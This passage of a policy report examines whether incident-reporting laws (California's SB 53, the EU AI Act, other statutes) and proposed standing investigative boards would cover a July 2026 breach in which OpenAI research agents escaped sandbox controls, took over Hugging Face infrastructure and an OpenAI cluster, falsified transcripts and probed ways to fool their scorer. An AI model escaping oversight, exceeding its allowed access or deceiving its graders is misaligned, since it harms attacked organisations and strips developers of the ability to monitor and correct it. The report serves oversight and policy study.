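Damage to another company's computers is much less likely to count. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories require actual harm. Two require death or bodily injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The July agents injured nobody. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third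 of its infrastructure, but nothing published suggests a cost near $1 billion.

Because of these thresholds, a lab would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights under the first category if nobody was harmed, even if a foreign intelligence service stole them. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that includes weight thefts causing property damage, but that definition does not apply to the duty to report.

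The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and a lab must report a case only if it meets every part of the definition.

| Part of the definition | Evidence that July meets it | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts and looked for ways to fool the scorer | OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see |
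| It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Agents escaped the network controls and altered records | They escaped mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not necessarily deception |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, not whether it deceives or escapes | A broad reading of "this behavior" could include hacking in general |
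| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists as routes to catastrophe | The damage was small, and the link to mass casualties is indirect |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The falsified transcripts, which became public in August, make the first part easier to establish. On the third part, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the statute as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

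They consider the last part the hardest to satisfy. A lawyer for the state could reply that the law requires evidence of increased risk, not of a near-catastrophe, and that agents with administrative control of a platform used by many AI developers could have done far more damage than they did. The opposing argument is that almost any gain in a model's hacking ability increases the risk a little, so the word "materially" would mean nothing if the July incident qualified.

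California's government has taken the narrower view. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The reports on the falsified transcripts came out 16 days later. Snow's view carries weight because his office receives labs' incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue a lab for failing to file one, and a court would then decide what the definition means.

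Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are meant to produce information, but on Snow's reading a lab must already know whether its model was deceptive before it can tell whether a report is due. METR and Redwood Research's team learned the extent of the falsified transcripts only late in its visits. A lab investigating by itself could easily miss a 72-hour deadline for the same reason, although the "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois does not require proof.

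If the breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on July 20, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, California would have required a report by August 4. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23. A regulator could argue that either deadline should be counted from June 27, when staff saw agents break through network controls.

Two other requirements in SB 53 can bring the same facts to light. Large labs must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, which must cover the risk of a model getting around oversight. A lab that breaks its framework can face a penalty even if it had no incident to report. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI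 disputes this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The July breach under the EU rules

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. The main model in the July incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the exclusion may apply to it. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, and the exclusion does not clearly cover tests of a public model. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase was written for planned trials, and it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that escapes into the real world.

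The code goes further than the Act on this point, since its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline fits the July incident best and would have expired on July 25. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI could argue that a breach counts only if it also caused one of the listed harms, most plausibly serious harm to Hugging Face's property.

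The timing also limits what the Commission can do about the July breach. The duty to report had applied for nearly a year, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, two weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach.

### Other duties to report

Ordinary cybersecurity and privacy laws mostly place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data the intruder reached. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. California's breach law covers fewer kinds of data. For example, it covers an email address only in combination with a password or security answer that gives access to the account.

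The only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face in July was five datasets connected with hacking tests, so these laws may have required little. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on another company is a clearer case because the agent downloaded the email addresses of all that company's users. If those users were in the EU, the company would probably have had to assess the breach and report it. But it could do so only if it noticed the breach, and none of the three state AI laws requires a lab to warn companies its agents have attacked.

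Congress passed a broader law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires organisations in critical sectors to report substantial incidents within 72 hours, but only once a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Under the proposal, a large technology company could fall within the information technology sector. If the rule had been in effect, OpenAI might have had to report, as the victim, its agents' takeover of its research cluster on July 19.

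Companies listed on a US stock exchange must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule did not apply to OpenAI in July, but it would once the company sold shares to the public.

### The first compulsory audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab may not make payment depend on the result. The lab must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it may require the auditor to work on site and take no notes. The lab must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

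These terms are stronger than those METR had in July, because the lab cannot refuse an audit or limit it to certain dates. But the lab still chooses the auditor, who checks whether the lab complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. If a lab's framework barely covers research sandboxes, an auditor could find full compliance even if agents were passing messages through a package service. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits.

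State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required audits in California, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed Wiener's milder SB 53 a year later. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July breach.

### Who can demand records?

The California office that receives incident reports must review them, but SB 53 does not let it question a lab's staff or inspect its systems. Other authorities have more power, usually under older, more general laws.

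| Authority | Records | Staff testimony | Systems | Keeping evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 | Only what the lab must submit | No | No | No |
| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Through a court, during a lawsuit | The lab must keep evidence once it expects a lawsuit |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes | No express power to compel it | Can test a model and request its source code | Signatories of the code promise to keep incident records for five years |
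| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | Yes, under oath | No routine right to inspect | A company must keep relevant records once it knows of an investigation |
| Committees of Congress | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | No | A company that destroys records under subpoena risks prosecution |
| FBI and prosecutors | Yes, by warrant or subpoena | Yes, before a grand jury | Yes, with a warrant | They can seize evidence |

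The Commission has the most relevant technical power, because it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and fine a lab that refuses access. It can also demand that a lab reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It usually starts by requesting information, and it can fine a lab for an incorrect or misleading answer.

Unlike the NTSB, none of these authorities has a rule that automatically requires evidence to be preserved. A lab usually has to keep evidence only once it expects a lawsuit or investigation, and by then it may have deleted containers or deactivated a model. SB 53 requires labs to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years but has no similar rule for transcripts or checkpoints.

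The FBI could get a warrant quickly, but only with evidence of a crime. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That law generally requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any. Lowenstein Sandler says hacking law and state trespass law may both be relevant, but that even proof that an agent understood its targets were real would not settle whether there was legal intent.

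### The current inquiries

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the July breach, and the state has also sued OpenAI. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal messages and question staff under oath, which could reveal why employees let the June run continue. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably resist some of those demands, and a settlement could end the case before the answers become public.

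According to Reuters, an FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could examine whether a lab kept its safety promises. Its investigations normally stay confidential until it brings a case or reaches a settlement, and it has no duty to explain what caused an incident.

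Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry into OpenAI's decision to continue testing. A company doesn't have to comply with a letter from one member of Congress unless a committee issues a subpoena. Mission Local reports that members who demanded key records from OpenAI had little success. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urges the government to evaluate systemic failures with the aim of regulating, which would require records from several labs.

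An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal in June, which gives Australia its own reason to investigate. Its parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, but enforcing a summons against staff or records in California is difficult. The committees may therefore learn more from Australian officials, who can explain when OpenAI warned them and what their own logs recorded.

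### Would stricter duties discourage disclosure?

Timothy Laseter of the Darden School fears that strict rules will lead companies to hide flaws. According to Buie-Moltz, he thinks policy should above all maximise rapid disclosure and shared repairs, because frontier systems change too quickly for familiar forms of oversight.

Arnold and Llerena reply that a voluntary system has the same flaw, since companies that reveal problems attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They would require labs to report a wider range of incidents, starting with a simple notice and following with a fuller report after containing the damage. They also suggest confidential handling and, in some cases, anonymous or combined reports. But if a lab has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the lab has a reason to assess less.

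Voluntary disclosure has produced unusually detailed accounts of some incidents, but outsiders cannot tell how many others the labs have kept to themselves. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May 2026, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident, so California had no right to a report.

Laseter's concern still matters when choosing who receives the reports. In California, reports go first to an emergency office and are exempt from public records requests. Illinois also keeps them from the public, but labs must send them directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them under the Act. Labs can be penalized for failing to report or for breaking other rules, not for having an incident, but their lawyers may still advise them to write as little as possible.

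OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach. Buie-Moltz reports that the bill includes risk management, independent audits and incident reporting. A wider definition of a reportable incident would have brought the breach to a regulator's attention, but the regulator would also have needed the power to follow up.

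## How could a standing body investigate AI lab incidents?

A regulator that receives an incident report still needs someone to find out what happened and why. The United States has permanent bodies that do this for transport and chemical accidents, and from 2022 to 2025 it had one for cyber incidents. All three were set up to prevent repeat failures and leave punishment to others, but their powers and results differ widely.

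### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same political party. About 400 staff support them, and the Board also draws on the manufacturers it admits as parties to an investigation. The Board can remove a party that misuses its position. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash because the company had published information that investigators had not yet checked.

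Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's reports as evidence, though they may use its investigators' separate factual reports. A manufacturer can therefore help the Board find a cause without giving plaintiffs a finding they can use against it in court, and victims can still get the facts.

The Board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. In 1969, after two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, it called for automatic controls that stop a train before a collision. Congress required such a system in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

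A subpoena also cannot produce a record that does not exist. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of audio and had recorded over the event before anyone secured it. Boeing could not find a record of the factory work in which its staff had removed the panel and left out the bolts. An AI board would face the same problem with a lab that deletes its containers when a run ends.

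### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 on a similar plan, with five Senate-confirmed members, subpoena power, non-binding recommendations and limits on the use of its conclusions in court. It did not start work until 1998, and it has often been slow. The Board took until May 2014 to complete its report on an April 2010 explosion that killed seven workers at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington. It published its last volumes on the Deepwater Horizon explosion six years after the accident. The rig's owner, Transocean, had fought the Board's subpoenas in court and lost its appeal in 2014.

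Staffing was part of the problem, as the Board had only one member for more than a year from May 2020. Its annual budget is about $14 million, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the Board. An AI board with the same legal powers and resources might publish its findings long after the lab had retired the model.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year. Its members were government officials and private-sector experts who kept their regular jobs. It had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to take part.

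The board completed three reviews. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes them. Greene led the team that drafted Biden's order and later served on the board. The board's 2022 report covered a flaw in Log4j, logging software used worldwide. Its 2023 report covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large organisations with simple tactics. Greene thinks Lapsus$ was a poor choice of topic because the industry already knew the group well and the board had no special insight to add.

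The board's third and most important report, in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had got into Microsoft's email service and read the accounts of senior US officials. It found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers got a crucial signing key, but told the board in November 2023 that it was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. A board without subpoena power can therefore achieve a lot when the company cooperates, but Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because it sells heavily to the US government.

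Others found the board's early work shallow. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that the board's members had neither the time nor the freedom for a thorough investigation. She compared the board to an air crash inquiry staffed by the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

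The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone networks, when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees that month. Four Senate Democrats later asked the department to revive the board, according to MeriTalk. By September 2025, according to Greene, the administration had kept the order that created the board but had appointed no new members. The administration does not appear to have appointed any since, and in November 2026 members of both parties proposed a new board instead.

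NTSB members serve fixed terms, as would members of Markey's proposed board. Fixed terms would make a similar mass dismissal harder but might not prevent it. In May 2025, President Trump removed an NTSB member before his term ended.

### The proposals of 2026

The July breach prompted calls for a one-off inquiry first and bills later. On July 30, according to MeriTalk, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI asked the White House to investigate with independent auditors. The coalition, whose signatories included Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, also wanted the findings to inform a rules-based process for assessing advanced models. Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to investigate.

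Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a permanent federal body to investigate AI lab incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their plan. Investigators could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect the labs, investigations would begin only when clear triggers are met and would cover only the incident itself. One agency would have priority, so a lab would not face several technical inquiries at once.

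Two bills would create investigating boards. Senator Ed Markey introduced one on September 24, as Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. The board would closely resemble the NTSB, with five Senate-confirmed members and subpoena power. It would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

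Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that managed the CSRB. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, connects the bill with a series of technology outages, so its sponsors are concerned with more than AI labs.

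| Proposal | Main power | Where it would sit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter | One investigation with outside auditors | White House | Request of July 30 |
| Institute for Law & AI | Compelled documents and testimony; examination of systems | One federal body | Published idea, not a bill |
| Markey's bill | Subpoena | Independent board that coordinates with the Commerce Department | Introduced, not law |
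| ROOT CAUSE Act | Reviews, with rules on access to information | CISA | Introduced, not law |

A July draft from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Secretary of Commerce, with members chosen by the Secretary and the heads of CISA and NIST. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its two-year term ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They may find more support then. Johnson (2026) reports that House Democrats promised at a December 2 hearing to open investigations of AI companies in January.

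Outside the United States, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 already provides for a body close to this one. Its Cyber Incident Review Board reviews incidents without assigning fault and can demand documents that companies do not hand over voluntarily. The board may examine incidents that involve new or complex methods, which plausibly include an AI agent's intrusion into a government health portal, but the minister must approve the terms of each review. In the Netherlands, the general accident investigator, the Dutch Safety Board, also handles digital failures. It has reported on the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites, and on flaws in Citrix software. These reports show that an existing accident board can learn to investigate software, though neither case required it to run the attacker again, as an investigation of an AI agent might.

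### What should start an investigation?

The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, which leaves little room for political pressure over which ones to examine. An AI board with 30 staff could not investigate every agent that probes a sandbox. The ROOT CAUSE Act would require published selection criteria and a majority vote for each investigation. This would protect a small staff from overload, but it would also let a majority avoid an embarrassing case.

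Greene would limit a review board to specific incidents with serious, systemic effects that nobody else is examining adequately. The July breach might not qualify, because its known damage was modest and METR was about to study it. Markey's bill might not cover it either, because the bill concentrates on federal systems and critical infrastructure, while Hugging Face hosts AI models.

A trigger for investigation is more reliable if it is based on what the agent did rather than on the damage, which often depends on luck. The board could be required to investigate whenever a lab's agent gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation, and could choose which escapes to investigate when nobody is harmed. Someone would also have to report incidents to the board. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, a separate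 bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model trying to evade human oversight.

### Powers, and their separation from punishment

Greene now supports a limited subpoena power that requires approval from officials outside the board, and expects that companies would rarely force the board to use it. Wheeler also favoured subpoena power, but only for an independent board, because executives on the CSRB could have used it against competitors. The Transocean case shows that a company willing to go to court can still delay an investigation for years. A preservation order is therefore more urgent than a subpoena, because a lab could permanently delete transcripts while lawyers spend months arguing over access to them.

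Labs will cooperate more readily if the findings can't be used against them. John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told the Senate committee that anything a company gives such a board should stay out of lawsuits, enforcement actions and public records requests. This goes further than the NTSB's protection. A lab could keep a damaging log out of court by handing it to the board, and victims and prosecutors would lose evidence they can now get. A better rule would follow the NTSB's and protect the board's analysis, as well as what employees say in interviews, but leave the underlying records available to anyone with a legal right to them.

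Where the board is housed also affects companies' trust. During the response to Salt Typhoon, companies feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the CSRB. Greene spent weeks reassuring them and thinks tying the board so closely to CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. The ROOT CAUSE Act would place the new board at CISA too.

### Secrets, conflicts and scarce experts

A full report on a breakout could teach attackers how to repeat it and give rivals details of how the lab trains its models, but a report that leaves out too much can't convince anyone. US aviation law strikes a workable compromise by forbidding the NTSB to release cockpit recordings but letting it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise read everything and publish the passages its conclusions depend on. The lab could object to publishing a passage, but the board would decide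 and would say what kind of material it had removed. Wheeler would keep classified information out of investigations altogether, partly because requiring security clearances would shrink an already small pool of investigators.

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab, want to, or own shares in one. Miller's members disagreed about whether industry experts should sit on the CSRB. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council argued at the same hearing that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members and a list of substitutes for those who have to step aside. Greene adds that substitutes should be able to vote.

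Hiring that core would be hard. Most US civil-service salaries are capped at about $200,000, far below what labs pay experienced researchers. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since early 2025, including specialists who simulate attacks. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) puts the departures at around 1,000. A board inside CISA would compete for staff with the rest of the agency, which is already short of them. A bill introduced with the ROOT CAUSE Act would test a way for CISA to bring in AI specialists from universities, national laboratories and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. An investigating board could borrow specialists in the same way, if it kept them away from cases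 involving their employers.

### Running the model again

Investigators need to run the model, but moving its weights to a government building creates another copy for someone to steal. If the weights stay at the lab, the lab controls the machines and could give investigators a different version. The safest compromise is probably a sealed copy on an isolated cluster at the lab. The board would record the copy's digital fingerprint on the day of the preservation order, and starting the model would require one person from the board and one from the lab. The board would also need its own small cluster for analysing transcripts, so that its speed did not depend on how much computing power the lab provided.

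This arrangement creates a safety risk. OpenAI deactivated the main July model because it had behaved dangerously, and a board that keeps such a model available has to contain it better than its developer did.

### Incidents across borders

In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered it may send representatives. No treaty gives countries a similar right when a US lab's agent breaks into a foreign system.

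In the Australian portal case, OpenAI sent its findings to a general government inbox, according to Johnson's article on Markey's bill, which cites the BBC. A national board could at least maintain a contact in each partner country, pass on a warning within hours and let the affected country send an investigator. Governments would be reluctant to give foreign officials access to a frontier model, so the investigator might see only the transcripts and logs that concern the affected system.

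### Deadlines and follow-up

Greene would wait to start an inquiry until responders have contained the incident, because an inquiry takes up responders' time and makes companies cautious about sharing information. In a lab, however, evidence can be lost during that wait. The board can avoid much of this problem by ordering the lab to preserve evidence immediately and leaving most interviews until the attack is over.

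A standing body could release findings sooner by publishing in stages. METR argues that narrower initial investigations could give the public basic facts before a full investigation ends. International aviation rules already call for a preliminary report about 30 days after an accident.

Recommendations need a follow-up procedure. The US Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any. A lab could have the same duty and have to publish its answers. Binding recommendations would work faster, but they would turn the board into a regulator and give labs reason to contest its findings as they would a fine.

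### The July breach under one design

Suppose Congress had created an independent board before July 2026. Victims and labs would have had to tell the board within 24 hours when an agent entered an outside system. The board would have had the power to issue subpoenas, interview staff and order that evidence be preserved, but not to punish anyone or stop a lab's work.

| Date | What the board would do | What happened |
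|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Takes Hugging Face's report of an unknown agent, orders it to keep its logs, and sends the attacker's traces to every frontier lab with an order to search and keep theirs | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible |
| July 17–18 | Collects the labs' answers | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
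| July 19 | Confirms which runs match the traces, if OpenAI has found them | Agents took over an OpenAI research cluster |
| July 20–21 | Orders OpenAI to keep the checkpoints, transcripts, package mirror data, staff messages and on-call records from April 20 onwards | OpenAI made the connection and disclosed it |
| July 22–29 | Seals a copy of each model and interviews the on-call staff, researchers and response leaders | OpenAI stopped using the main model; METR agreed its terms |
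| August 20 | Publishes interim facts and any urgent warnings | METR and OpenAI published on August 26 |
| September–December | Reruns the models, searches training data and compares cases at other labs | OpenAI changed its controls; other inquiries began |
| January 2027 | Sends a draft to OpenAI, Hugging Face and the mirror's maker, JFrog, for comment | – |
| March 2027 | Publishes the final report, with comments it did not accept | – |

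The greatest benefit might have come in the first three days. During its investigation, Hugging Face found the network name of OpenAI's mirror. If it had extracted that name by July 16, OpenAI could have recognised it with a simple search. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its review, so OpenAI could plausibly have answered by July 18. It might then have stopped the runs before agents took over its cluster on July 19. But an early match was not certain, because responders were still decoding the agents' traffic.

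The interim report would have appeared only six days before the reports that OpenAI and METR published, and would probably have contained less about the agents' reasoning. METR's voluntary review was fast and worked well on the questions it covered.

The board's advantage would be that it could investigate questions outside METR's scope. It could ask the on-call staff why they let the run continue on June 27, and find out who approved the restart on July 7 and what that person had read. It could examine the July 19 compromise and test OpenAI's repairs. With a sealed copy of the main model, it could measure how often the model attacked other systems when its task was possible, or when no other agents were present. It could also establish whether training had rewarded such behaviour and whether other labs had seen the same signs in May.

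A standing body might still not get full answers. Employees facing a lawsuit may say little on their lawyers' advice, and the nine researchers who spoke to METR voluntarily may have been more open than they would be under a subpoena. Even after hundreds of reruns, investigators might be unsure why the model acted as it did.

The board would cost roughly $5 million. Twelve investigators for eight months, at $300,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $2.4 million. Five times the computing credits that METR used would cost $2 million, and travel, legal work and a secure room might add $600,000. This estimate leaves out retraining a frontier model to test a cause, which would cost much more. Five million dollars is small for OpenAI but more than a third of the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. OpenAI would also lose staff time to interviews and document searches while trying to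 repair its systems.

Earlier reporting could have achieved more. If labs also had to report harmless escapes within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to notify the board in late May and again by June 30. Two notices about the same package service in five weeks might have prompted the board to visit before the tests resumed. This assumes that the staff who saw the escapes recognised them as reportable, and in May they apparently did not.

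### Are there enough incidents?

The CSRB completed only three reviews in three years, and Greene warns that a board should not go looking for cases just to appear busy. Serious AI incidents might be equally rare in some years, leaving expensive specialists with little to do.

METR's 44 cases and the break-ins by several labs' agents within months of one another suggest that a standing board would have enough to investigate for now. If such incidents become rare, the board can keep a small permanent staff and call in trained reservists for a major case. Between accidents, NTSB staff follow up recommendations, study trends and train others. A lab board could use quiet months to practise with each lab's logs and sealed-model procedure, which would save days after a real incident.

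### Does the technology move too fast?

Representative Eric Burlison asked at the December hearing what use a rule would be if the technology changed during the two or three years Congress took to write it. His concern applies less to an investigating board, because Congress would define its powers once and the board could adapt its methods to each incident. Herr noted that US aviation took about 50 years to get from its first investigating body in the 1920s to the present NTSB, so Congress should expect to revise the first version of the board.

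Reports may still arrive late. A finding about one model's training could be of little use after the lab has replaced the model twice, but findings about people and procedures stay useful longer. In September, OpenAI was still slow to stop a run, in a different incident and with better monitoring, so a report on how its staff make that decision would have been as useful then as in July.

### Would existing agencies be enough?

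At the same hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, made the best case for relying on existing law. He pointed out that people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, so the law can hold them to a standard of reasonable care. He wants Congress to do more oversight and the FTC to act more aggressively. Burlison mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Johnson notes that its intent requirement is hard to meet when nobody told the agent to break in.

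Chilson is right about human responsibility, and courts and the FTC can obtain records that METR could not. But they look for a violation and can stop once they have proved one or settled the case. Their threat of punishment also encourages employees to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts.

Instead of creating a new agency, Congress could fill that gap by giving the NTSB an AI office. The office would inherit the NTSB's legal protections and reputation for independence, though it would still have to hire the same scarce specialists. It could start sooner than a new board and avoid a delay like the Chemical Safety Board's eight-year wait to open. However, AI cases would compete with transport accidents for money and the board members' attention. Under either arrangement, Congress could first require labs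 to preserve evidence, since it could impose that duty without creating an agency.
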